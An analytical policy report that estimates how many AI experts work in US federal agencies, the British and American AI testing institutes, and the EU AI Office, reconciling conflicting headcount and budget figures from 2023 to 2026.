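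However, *The federal government shed 385,000 employees last year* (Rogelberg, 2026) described DOGE as having gutted the Digital Corps in 2025. Both accounts could be true if the class of 2024 was very large. The safest estimate is that between 25 and 125 surge hires remained in 2025. The lower figure is Quirarte's, and the upper one follows from the former officials' statement that most had left.

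Personnel records give firmer numbers for a much broader group. Defense One's *After pushing thousands of federal tech workers to leave last year* (2026) reports that 19,519 people left federal jobs in IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications between 20 January and 31 December 2025. The net loss was 17,228, so about 2,300 people joined.

Defense One also reported that layoffs accounted for only about 450 of these departures. The records use "layoff" in a narrow sense, so this figure doesn't rule out the claim that the administration pushed people out. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, an analysis of OPM's monthly files, notes that agencies recorded the firings of probationary staff under another category, where they can't be separated from other departures. Many more employees resigned or retired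 under an offer to leave early, and some say they did so under threat of a layoff. The government lost these employees' expertise whatever their reason for leaving, though the reason matters for judging the policy.

Totals for the whole workforce vary with the period and the type of employee counted. Defense One counted 352,285 departures in 2025 from the inauguration onwards. Rogelberg gave 386,826 for January 2025 to January 2026. Haddad found about 317,000, counting only permanent employees and excluding moves between agencies. None of these figures is wrong, but subtracting one source's arrivals from another's departures gives a meaningless result.

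OPM's *Getting Started* counts transfers as arrivals, along with new hires and rehires, so comparing headcounts at two dates is safer than adding up arrivals. The latest months also need correcting because agencies submit records late. Haddad expected the count of permanent hires for January to August 2026 to rise from 76,000 to about 82,000 once the late records came in. Some recent Defense Department data were missing.

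The IRS lost 63 employees who had been working on AI, according to a federal audit cited in FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). That is a quarter of the number hired in the whole surge. NIST, the parent body of the American testing center, shrank by 17 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the civilian workforce, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). But the science agencies lost the most people in administration and program management, so NIST did not necessarily lose 17 percent of its AI researchers.

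### Rehiring through Tech Force

In December 2025 the administration launched the U.S. Tech Force to bring technologists, mostly early in their careers, into government for two-year terms. The goal for the first group was 1,000 people. By 17 November 2026 about 500 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

The program shows why a count should use people who have started work rather than offers or announcements. In May 2026 OPM had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 were at work. About 60 were at work by June. Officials blamed the delay on slow onboarding and the rules that give military veterans preference in hiring. A report on the program in May could have given 1,000 (the goal), 200 (the number hired) or 10 (the number at work).

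It is unclear how many of the 500 are AI experts. The administration wants some of them to build AI systems for agencies, but its chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, told applicants that "anything even tangentially related to tech" would earn them a place. The 500 replace less than 3 percent of the net loss of technology workers in 2025, and many are less experienced than the people who left. Their terms last two years, so the government will have to replace them in 2028 or find them permanent posts.

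Other hiring has only partly recovered. Haddad found that permanent hiring across the government was still about a quarter below normal in the first eight months of 2026, while departures had returned to about their usual rate.

### Working out the net stock

Nobody has published a count of federal AI experts for both 2022 and 2026, but the available figures are enough for a rough calculation.

NSF estimated that 10,000 people in government had AI skills shortly before the surge. If other AI staff joined and left in equal numbers, the 250 surge hires brought the total to 10,250 at the end of 2024. Losses among AI staff in 2025 are unknown. If their number fell by 11 percent, Haddad's figure for the permanent federal workforce, about 9,100 remained.

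If their numbers fell as fast as those of technology workers, the loss was larger. A net loss of 17,228 is about 17 percent of the roughly 100,000 people in NSF's wider digital workforce, which would leave about 8,500. The percentage is approximate because NSF and Defense One did not count exactly the same jobs. Tech Force then adds zero to 500 people, depending on how many of its engineers have AI skills. The total for November 2026 is between 8,500 and 9,600, or 4 to 15 percent fewer than at the start.

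The table compares this estimate with two others that count more narrowly or more broadly. For 2026, the last row includes Tech Force but no other arrivals or departures.

| Group | Before the surge | Late 2024 | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge hires and Tech Force engineers in post | 0 | 250 | 25 to 125 | 525 to 625 |
| Federal staff with AI skills | 10,000 | 10,250 | 8,500 to 9,100 | 8,500 to 9,600 |
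| Technology workers, change since January 2025 | not available | 0 | −17,228 | about −16,700 |

People could use accurate figures from the same data to support different conclusions. A supporter of the Biden administration could stop in late 2024 and report growth, while a critic of the Trump administration could stop at the end of 2025 and report a collapse. A supporter of the Trump administration could compare the 500 Tech Force engineers with the 250 surge hires and report that the government now recruits twice as many technologists, which is true but leaves out everyone who left.

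The broad group is more likely to have shrunk than grown. It would have grown only if AI staff shrank by less than about 7 percent in 2025, assuming every Tech Force engineer has AI skills, or by less than about 2 percent, assuming none do. Losses that small seem unlikely when the whole permanent workforce shrank by 11 percent and recent hires were among the easiest to dismiss. Further research could survey a few large agencies to see whether their AI staff fell by more than these percentages.

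The calculation leaves out people who were already in government and learned about AI after 2023. Auditors cited by FedTech found that use of generative AI grew ninefold across 11 federal agencies between 2023 and 2024. NSF's definition includes anyone who uses AI skills at work, so the AI workforce by that measure may have grown greatly despite the departures. But this would be growth in a different skill, because an employee who has learned to summarise documents with a chatbot cannot necessarily judge whether the model behind it is dangerous.

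### How many worked on frontier AI

Few of the people in these counts appear to have worked on overseeing frontier AI. According to the White House, surge hires were looking at how AI could speed up permits, advising on AI investments across the government, and writing policy for the government's own use of AI. The Department of Homeland Security was recruiting 50 technologists to work on air travel, border security, cyber threats and child sexual abuse. Bennett's examples were shorter waits at the Social Security Administration, simpler tax filing and better tracking of veterans' medical care.

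There were probably exceptions. The task force told the president that new hires would be "ensuring powerful AI models are safe for the public", and one of the surge's three official purposes was to build capacity for regulation and policy. People who could test frontier models would most naturally have worked at NIST's testing center. But the published totals do not separate hires by purpose, so they do not show how many people did this kind of work.

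Government-wide data would also be poor at detecting a change in such a small group. If one in ten surge hires worked on frontier AI, that would be 25 people. Losing all of them might remove much of the civilian government's ability to test a frontier model, but it would reduce a stock of 10,000 by only 0.25%, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

The job advertisements are more promising for this purpose because they describe duties. One person could read all 318 from 2024 and sort them by whether the job involves building tools for an agency, setting rules for the government's own use of AI, or judging systems made by outside developers. The researcher could then ask the agencies how many jobs in the last group they filled and whether the people they hired are still there.

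The task force's report (Executive Office of the President, 2024) describes a short survey of 161 employees at 36 agencies. About half had no access to the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI, and about half said there was no clear way to request it. The sample was small and may not represent the whole workforce, but the results suggest that some agencies had hired people for work before the tools to do it were available.

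## How many experts the British and American testing institutes have

A gain or loss of 25 frontier AI specialists would barely change a government-wide count, so the testing institutes need to be counted separately. Britain has fairly good data. Its science department had one frontier AI researcher in June 2023, and UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff by the spring of 2026. The US government publishes no headcount for its testing center, but budget documents and press reports suggest it has between 17 and 35 employees.

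### The British headcount

In June 2023 the department's only frontier AI researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join that April, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The next figure, 14 researchers, comes from the parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament. It probably dates from between 7 September and early November 2023, because the answer uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, which the team had only in that period.

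The institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the team had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at over 30 in May. DSIT reported over 100 technical staff in its accounts for the year to March 2026.

| Date | Researchers or technical staff | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
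|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September to October 2023 | 14 | over 50, then 150 |
| January to February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given |
| March 2026 | over 100 | not given |

From May 2024 to March 2026 the institute grew by about 70 people, a net gain of roughly three a month. Steady growth would have put it at 52 people in December 2024, within the target range, but hiring may have come in bursts, so this is not evidence that the institute met its target.

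The label also changed from "technical researchers" to "technical staff", which may include engineers who maintain software but don't design tests. This change could explain part of the increase, but is unlikely to explain a tripling.

A freedom of information request could fill the two-year gap if it covered the number of technical staff in post on 31 March of each year, their grades, start dates and working hours, and the number who left during the year. The request has become more urgent because the new government decided in July 2026 to disband DSIT and create a larger department covering business, science and trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko asked in the House of Lords whether the institute could keep up its momentum during the change. The next accounts will cover a different department, which may also interrupt the data.

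### Adding up years of experience

In its first year the British team judged itself mainly by its members' total years of frontier AI research experience, which Hogarth called its "core KPI", or key performance indicator. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that it had tripled its research capacity in seven weeks, meaning that total experience had risen from 50 years to 150. The number of researchers did not necessarily triple.

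The measure has one advantage over a headcount, in that it reflects changes in experience. If a researcher with ten years' experience leaves and a new graduate arrives, the headcount stays the same but the total falls by about ten years, which is worth knowing in a team of 14.

The main weakness of this measure is that the progress reports do not define frontier AI research. If the 168 years of experience reported for January 2024 belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged 7.3 years each and had started, on average, in 2016. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only in 2017. The total must therefore include a good deal of earlier work on machine learning. Some of that work is useful for testing a language model, but it is not what most readers would understand by experience with frontier models.

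Part-time staff also complicate the count. Yarin Gal joined as research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and two founders of a nonprofit came on secondment. If the team counted their years of experience in full, someone who worked one day a week added as much to the total as a full-time colleague with equal experience.

The total also rises without any hiring. Twenty people who stay for three months add five years between them, more than a quarter of the reported rise from 150 to 168.

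A hypothetical team of ten shows how much these choices can change the result. One member is a professor with 25 years in machine learning who works one day a week, and the other nine are full-time graduates with one year each. Their combined experience is 34 years, but it falls to 10 if only the last five years count and the professor's years count in proportion to time worked.

Headcount and experience together are more informative than either alone. Between the autumn of 2023 and February 2024, the number of researchers rose by 64 percent but their combined experience rose by only 12 percent. The new recruits may have been much less experienced, or the people who left may have had many years of experience. The two counts may also have covered slightly different people. The May 2024 report gave the number of researchers but no longer included their combined experience.

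A better measure would be the number of full-time staff who have designed and run a test of a frontier model, along with their median years of relevant experience, which one famous recruit would hardly change.

### Estimating the American headcount

The American center's staff are easier to describe than to count. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six small teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemical and biological risks, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. Some employees also have their own web pages, such as NIST's *Jodi Casabianca* (2026), which identifies a research scientist on the applied systems team. Counting the people with such pages on a given date, after checking that each still works there, would give a minimum headcount.

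NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives 93 posts for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2026. That is the maximum for CAISI, as the center was then called, which accounted for only some of these posts because NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs its own AI program.

The same document allows a closer estimate. CAISI's regular budget of $11 million was about 19 percent of NIST's AI money. If posts were divided in the same proportion, CAISI had about 18 of the 93.

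The other estimate uses the cost of new staff. NIST asked for $16.1 million to give CAISI 34 more posts. It expected these to amount to 25 full-time workers in the first year, assuming posts would be empty a quarter of the time. Pay and benefits for the 25 came to $5.1 million, or about $203,000 each, which was 32 percent of the request. If CAISI already spent 32 percent of its $11 million on staff at the same cost per person, it had about 17 staff. If it spent the full $11 million on staff and nothing on computing or contracts, it had 54.

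Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which provides a check from outside government, reports that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. If this refers to technical staff, CAISI had about 33 or slightly more.

| Method | Estimate for CAISI in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All AI posts at NIST | at most 93 | includes other parts of NIST |
| Whole $11 million spent on staff | at most 54 | leaves nothing for computing or contracts |
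| Transformer's comparison with UK AISI | about 33 | may refer to all staff |
| Share of NIST's AI budget | 18 | assumes the same cost per post across NIST |
| Spending pattern of the requested expansion | 17 | existing spending may differ |

The estimates of 17 to 33 are the most believable, and 35 allows for UK AISI having slightly more than 100 technical staff. These figures cover only federal employees. CAISI also works with guest researchers and nonprofits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. In March, NIST (2026) told its outside advisers that CAISI leads a taskforce of specialists from the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and other agencies. These people should be counted in separate columns.

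It is even harder to tell how many people the center lost in early 2025. That February, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of a program for the semiconductor industry. Axios described the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, as gutted. But the 497 were spread across all of NIST, and the center could have employed only a small fraction of them. The article also described planned cuts, so it does not show how many people NIST eventually dismissed.

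The budget submission gives staffing for 2025 but can't settle the matter. Full-time equivalents were 83 percent of posts in each of AI, quantum science and biotechnology. The matching figures suggest that NIST divided its total among programs by a formula. If so, they would not show the loss of half a small team. Dated copies of staff pages from January and June 2025 would be better evidence.

### Reconciling the budgets

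Most of the disagreement about the American budget comes from mislabeled figures. According to a letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (2026), NIST received $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026, including $55 million for AI, of which $10 million was for CAISI. The $1.85 billion is a poor guide to AI expertise because it includes $663 million for projects that members of Congress had chosen.

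The Associated Press report published by ABC News used the $10 million figure, which is a ceiling because Congress allowed "up to" that amount, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Transformer's figure of about $15 million adds half of a $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for government technology projects, because the center was to spend the award over two years. GSA announced the award in July 2024 in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Whether the award is a loan, as Transformer says, or a one-time grant, as a member of Congress called it, it is temporary, so $10 million or $11 million is the better figure for the center's regular budget.

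Sources also differ on the 2027 budget that NIST requested for the center. The budget submission gives $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a later presentation, gives $28 million. Both add an increase to the center's existing $11 million, but the submission measures that increase from the inflation-adjusted 2026 level, which makes it $16 million, and the presentation measures it from the unadjusted level, which makes it $17 million. Both give $73 million as the request for NIST's AI work as a whole.

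The center's regular funding has not grown since its first full year. Congress also allowed it up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024, and a request for $10 million more failed, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

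The AI Security Institute's £66 million a year is about $88 million at an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. That is 5.9 times Transformer's American figure of $15 million, which matches its "almost six times", and 8.0 times the $11 million in NIST's documents, in line with the Associated Press report's "about one-eighth". With $10 million the ratio would be closer to nine. The two published ratios are therefore consistent with the same British budget and differ only in whether they include the temporary American money. Six to one is a fairer comparison of what each body could spend in 2026, while eight to one better reflects what each can rely on.

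Neither ratio measures relative expertise. UK AISI had only about three times the staff, so it had roughly twice as much money per person. Pay can't explain this difference, because even a hundred people on £135,000, the top of the range the institute advertised for a senior post, would cost £13.5 million before pensions and taxes, about a fifth of its budget. Much of the rest presumably goes on computing, outside contracts, grants and non-technical staff.

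An agency's funding can also exceed its spending. In fiscal year 2025, NIST received $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million of it, so using the full amount to measure activity would overstate that activity by a third.

### Pay, seniority and length of stay

Pay at the two institutes is similar. CAISI offered $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist in December 2025, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, and the British institute's range for a senior post is worth about $166,000 to $180,000. AI companies pay far more. The taskforce admitted in 2023, "We can't compete on compensation", and hoped to attract people through its mission. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000, which it calls a fraction of industry pay even for median AI talent. America First Policy Institute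 is an advocacy group that wants more federal capacity, but the taskforce conceded the same point even though it was trying to attract applicants.

CAISI requires US citizenship, which further limits recruitment. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that in Britain, rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff, and lengthy security clearance can stop experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing what they know in classified settings. UK AISI's headcount may therefore include foreign experts who cannot help with some of the most sensitive work.

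Grades provide a rough measure of seniority. Of the 34 posts that NIST requested, 29 are technical, and 10 of those are in the higher of two pay bands for experienced staff. According to USAJobs, that band requires experience of leading technical teams and projects. Grades are harder to inflate than total years of experience, but until NIST fills the posts, they show only what kind of person it wants to hire.

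Work at an AI developer is more direct evidence of skill, because only a few companies train frontier models. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team. Paul Christiano, the American center's head of AI safety in July 2026, previously ran OpenAI's work on language model alignment (making models behave as intended). Christiano was also on the British taskforce's advisory board in 2023, so adding up the names in both governments' announcements would count him twice.

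Counting papers is a weaker measure. In 2023 the taskforce claimed hundreds of papers at top conferences, but this total included its partners' papers, and the team was too new to have written many of the rest while in government. A fair count would include only work that staff did at the institute. Even that would be misleading for CAISI in 2026, because the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June, according to Transformer. NIST has since issued other work from the center, such as draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

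Measures of expertise should also count computing power, since an expert who can run a test only a few times may underestimate what a model can do. UK AISI has priority access to public supercomputers but shares them with other users. NIST's $16.1 million request included $1.8 million for equipment, though other parts of the request may pay for rented computing. The useful figure to compare would be the computing each institute actually used for tests in a year.

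The biggest gap in the evidence is turnover, because neither institute publishes a rate. The best substitute is to follow named people. Between September 2023 and February 2024 the British team announced six senior researchers: Gal, Irving, Leung, Rumman Chowdhury, David Krueger and Chris Summerfield. By February 2024 Krueger had returned to academic work, and Chowdhury had stepped down as research director to focus on other projects. UK AISI's current description of its leaders, which dates from September 2025 or later, includes Irving, Leung and Summerfield, so at least half of the six stayed for a year and a half or more. Gal isn't listed, but the list is short and may omit people who still work there.

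That is decent retention for people AI companies would gladly hire, although six leaders may not be typical of 100 staff. The taskforce had brought Krueger in to help plan its research before the Bletchley summit, so his early departure should count less as a failure to retain staff.

For the American center, the Associated Press is the only source on departures. It reported that the center "has experienced departures", without giving a number, and that it lacks a permanent director. None of the six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026, so the center was unlikely to replace people quickly if they left.

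### Whether a few outstanding people are enough

Hogarth argued in 2024 that "talent density is key", meaning that the average quality of a team matters more than its size. There is a good case for this, because designing a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon requires judgement that ten inexperienced people can't supply by working together. Outstanding researchers also attract others. When Hogarth and his colleagues began hiring, one potential recruit doubted that they would ever get someone like Irving, and the institute later used Irving's name to advertise its vacancies. The American center is a better test of the argument because it is so small. Transformer reports that its technical talent is widely considered among the strongest in Washington.

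A small center has few people who can fill in when somebody leaves. If CAISI has 20 employees in six teams, the average team has three or four people, and one resignation removes at least a quarter of it. UK AISI lists seven research areas, so 100 technical staff would mean about 14 people in each. One resignation would then remove about 7 percent of a team, though the loss is greater if the person who leaves designed the tests.

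An institute also needs enough experts to cover several models and subjects at once. Companies can release several models in the same month, and an expert in cyberattacks can't do the work of a missing biologist. According to Transformer, recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Differences in access or in what each institute allows companies to publish could explain part of this, but it is what one would expect if talented staff also need enough colleagues and money.

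An institute can keep some of its expertise when staff leave by writing its methods down. UK AISI built and publicly released Inspect, a software library for running tests, which preserves some of what its engineers know. Staff must still decide what to test and whether a surprising result is real. To measure the risk of losing that expertise, each institute could report how many people in each area have led a test from design to final judgement. If only one person has done so for biological weapons, the government could lose that ability with a month's notice.

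## How many experts the regulators with legal powers have

The British and American testing institutes depend on developers' cooperation, so their expertise does not show whether a regulator could challenge a company that refused to cooperate. The EU AI Office is the best place to look, because its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Published figures for its staff range from 36 to more than 140. Most of these figures are compatible, because they count different parts of the office. They suggest 20 to 40 people with technical backgrounds work on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The evidence is much weaker for national regulators in the EU, sector regulators in Britain and the American states.

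### Reconciling the figures for the EU AI Office

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the European Commission's AI Office had over 140 staff in total, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The member had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

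About half of the EU AI Office's 140 staff do work other than enforcing the AI Act, because only two of its six units enforce it, one for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance. An opinion piece in the European Business Review criticized the headline staff count for including people who work on tasks such as international coordination.

The two enforcing units had 71 people between them when the new powers took effect, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36, which would leave 35 for regulation and compliance. That is lower than Virkkunen's "over 40" for the evaluation unit. Some people may have left in the meantime, or Virkkunen may have included trainees or officials on loan from national governments. Uuk (2026),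 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times article from late September that put the safety unit at about 40. The true number is probably between 36 and the low forties.

On 31 July, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office was expanding by 38 people. These are probably the roughly 40 posts that the Commission expects to fill in 2027, for which applications were then still open. If so, the office had not hired the 38 people when enforcement began, and adding both figures to the 71 would count the same posts twice.

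| Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | more than 140 | announced size of the whole office at launch |
| May 2025 | 100 | whole office |
| September 2025 | more than 125 | whole office |
| 2026, before August | over 140 | whole office |
| July 2026 | 71 | the two enforcing units |
| July 2026 | 36 | the AI safety unit |
| 2027 | about 40 | planned extra posts in the two enforcing units |

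The first row shows why announcements are a poor baseline. The office was to have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Almost a year later it had 100 and hoped to reach 140 by the end of 2025, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The office grew by about 40 percent in its second year, but comparing the 2024 announcement with Virkkunen's 2026 answer would show no growth.

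Some of the office's staff already worked at the Commission. According to Euronews (2024), the original plan was for about 100 people, including 20 transferred from other parts of the Commission, with no extra money in the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027.

The office's duties have grown along with its staff. In November 2025 it planned to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). The office now also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. Even with more staff, it may therefore have no more time for each model than before.

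### How many of them are technical

Virkkunen said that most of the staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The context suggests she meant the safety unit's staff. A majority would be at least 19 of 36 people, or at least 21 of 41.

Two rougher methods give similar results. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the office in two rounds in 2024, although some may have left and others may have joined since. The other method applies UK AISI's share of technical staff, about 90 out of about 250 in August 2025, to the AI Office's 71 enforcement staff, which gives about 26 people.

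A range of 20 to 40 allows for a safety unit with almost entirely technical staff. That is about as many as the 17 to 35 people estimated for the whole American testing center, and well under half of UK AISI's technical staff. But having a technical background is a looser standard than being able to test a frontier model. Someone who has spent ten years securing company networks could probably learn to judge a model's hacking skills quite quickly, but would have no special advantage in judging whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

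The planned posts won't all go to technical people. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but doesn't give a number for each. An even split across the four groups would give ten technology specialists. That category is itself broad, and its ten sub-profiles include project managers, social scientists and forecasters as well as people who test models.

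Lawyers and case managers are still useful because the office has to run investigations and defend its decisions. The figure of 71 is therefore a reasonable measure of how many people can work on enforcement, but the range of 20 to 40 is a better measure of how many could question a company's technical evidence.

### What slowed hiring

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base salaries, in US dollars, for technical roles. METR, in the third row, is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

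| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The top of the EU pay range is below the bottom of the British one. EU staff pay little tax, so the difference in take-home pay is smaller than the table shows, but they still take home less than company staff. The company figures exclude shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

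New recruits have little job security. The Commission hires them as contract agents for one year and can extend their contracts to a total of six years. The posts depend on the 2027 budget and on the EU's long-term budget from 2028, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. For a researcher with a permanent job in London, the short first contract may matter more than the six-year limit.

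Candidates for the AI Office register in the database of the EU's central recruitment office and fill in a separate form for the AI Office. When a post opens, officials search the forms for the best matches, who may then have to take a multiple-choice test and attend an interview. Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Transformer that the process took several months and that some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

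Candidates for these posts must be EU citizens and know two official EU languages. There also seems to be informal pressure to balance nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any written rule required it. The American center also accepts only US citizens, but most of the leading AI companies are based in the US. UK AISI can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and at least two members of the AI Office moved there in 2025. The AI Office's safety unit had also recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI.

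The EU AI Office's two most important technical posts stayed empty for a long time. More than 100 days after the office was set up, it had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. The think tank contrasted this with the American institute, which had hired Paul Christiano at a similar stage. The office appointed Matthieu Delescluse as its safety head in December 2025, a year and a half after it was set up (Bertuzzi 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). He had worked in digital policy for two decades, which is useful for running a unit of regulators but different from the research backgrounds of UK AISI's leaders.

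The Commission advertised the adviser's post in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but it was still empty when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford.

Low pay doesn't fully explain this vacancy, because many people applied anyway. They may not have been good enough, but the Commission also preferred a European. In 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist for competition policy, and she withdrew after a political backlash. The Commission said at the time that EU rules allowed it to employ non-Europeans under certain conditions. The preference for a European adviser was therefore partly a political choice, and it reduced the number of candidates for a post where outstanding ones were already rare.

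### The case for 100 people in the safety unit

The most prominent proposal would more than double the safety unit, to 100 people, and raise the number working on the AI Act to 200. It appears in a July 2025 statement on the page for the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the Act. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting wrote the statement and took both numbers from an earlier group of AI experts.

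The experts had worked with the office for nine months and thought its staff were exceptional but too few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted a separate team for that. They also pointed out that UK AISI had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind although it had no regulation to enforce. It approached candidates directly, including on trips to California, paid more than government usually does, and hired faster. The experts wanted the Commission to change its recruitment rules as well as add posts.

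These are good reasons for a larger unit, but they don't explain why it should have 100 people instead of 70 or 150. A rough check is to divide the staff by the number of companies they supervise. The experts drafted the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties. A unit of 40 has about three to eight people for each of those companies, and a unit of 100 would have about seven to twenty. On this measure 100 looks reasonable, because a team of three would struggle to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control at one company while also following its new releases.

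The number of models could grow much faster than the number of staff. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the experts pointed to estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years. If 200 did, a unit of 100 people would have one person for every two models. The experts therefore asked the Commission to narrow the rules to the most advanced models, so that it would need fewer staff.

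Gardhouse and colleagues compared the AI Office with METR, which has 30 staff even though it focuses almost entirely on the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The comparison probably overstates the office's shortage of experts, because METR runs demanding tests itself, while the office can require companies to test their models and can pay contractors to run other tests. The office still needs people who can tell whether the results are sound. It also needs computing power for its own tests, and Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for getting it.

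Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, also argued in December 2024 that the two enforcing units should have at least 200 people between them. In 2026, eight think tanks asked the Commission to go from 36 to 160 officials by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). If the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027 and nobody leaves, the two units will have 111 people, a little over half of the 200 that the drafters and Voss wanted.

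### What the Scientific Panel adds

The 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel give the AI Office a range of knowledge that 20 to 40 technical staff can't have. The panel's subjects include how to classify models, how to evaluate them and how authorities should cooperate across borders, according to the European Commission. If a model raised an unusual question about, say, protein design, the office could consult a specialist it would have no reason to employ full time. Panel members are also well placed to criticise the office's methods, since their careers don't depend on the office.

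But panel members can only advise. Commission staff decide whether to open a case, draft the request for documents, check the answers and defend any fine. That work can take months of full-time effort, more than part-time advisers can give. The panel also needs staff to prepare its questions and supply the evidence. If nobody at the office noticed that a company had tested its model with too few attempts, the panel might never be asked about it unless one of its members spotted the problem.

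The panel also advises national authorities, so the office has to share the experts' time. The panel could be worth more than several extra staff if it improved even a few important decisions, but it would not replace them.

### National authorities in the EU

National authorities, mostly existing product-safety bodies, enforce most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues found that member states were still deciding how these authorities would work and how many people they would employ. The only staffing figure they gave was for Germany, where a September 2025 draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body.

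Germany alone would then have more people than the AI Office's two enforcing units, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The German posts were only a proposal, and the people who fill them would also advise companies and run a sandbox. Few would need to assess frontier models, because that is the AI Office's job. Some might be existing product inspectors with new titles. The German figure is also a poor guide to other countries, since smaller ones are unlikely to create nearly as many posts.

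Experience running regulatory sandboxes could be a substitute for a count of experts. Officials who run one see a developer's evidence before a product goes on sale and must question it. The AI Act as adopted required every member state to set one up by August 2026. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, reviewed all 27 states' preparations as of June 2025 and found that building capacity was a considerable challenge. Nineteen states already had a sandbox for financial technology, and Ahern suggested that a lack of technical expertise, staff or money might explain why the others did not.

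That is weak evidence of AI expertise, because the authority that enforces the AI Act may not benefit from a financial regulator's experience. Sandboxes also help few companies and take a lot of staff time, so opening one could leave an authority with fewer people for inspections.

Low staffing in 2026 may partly reflect the EU's decision to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives national authorities less reason to hire early. When they do hire, they will compete with the AI Office in Brussels for the same small group of specialists, and some of the people they hire may come from there.

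### British regulators

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Office, so its legal powers over AI belong to regulators such as Ofcom (communications), the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) and the Competition and Markets Authority. Aitken and colleagues' 2022 interviews give a baseline for these bodies, but they record opinions, not staff numbers.

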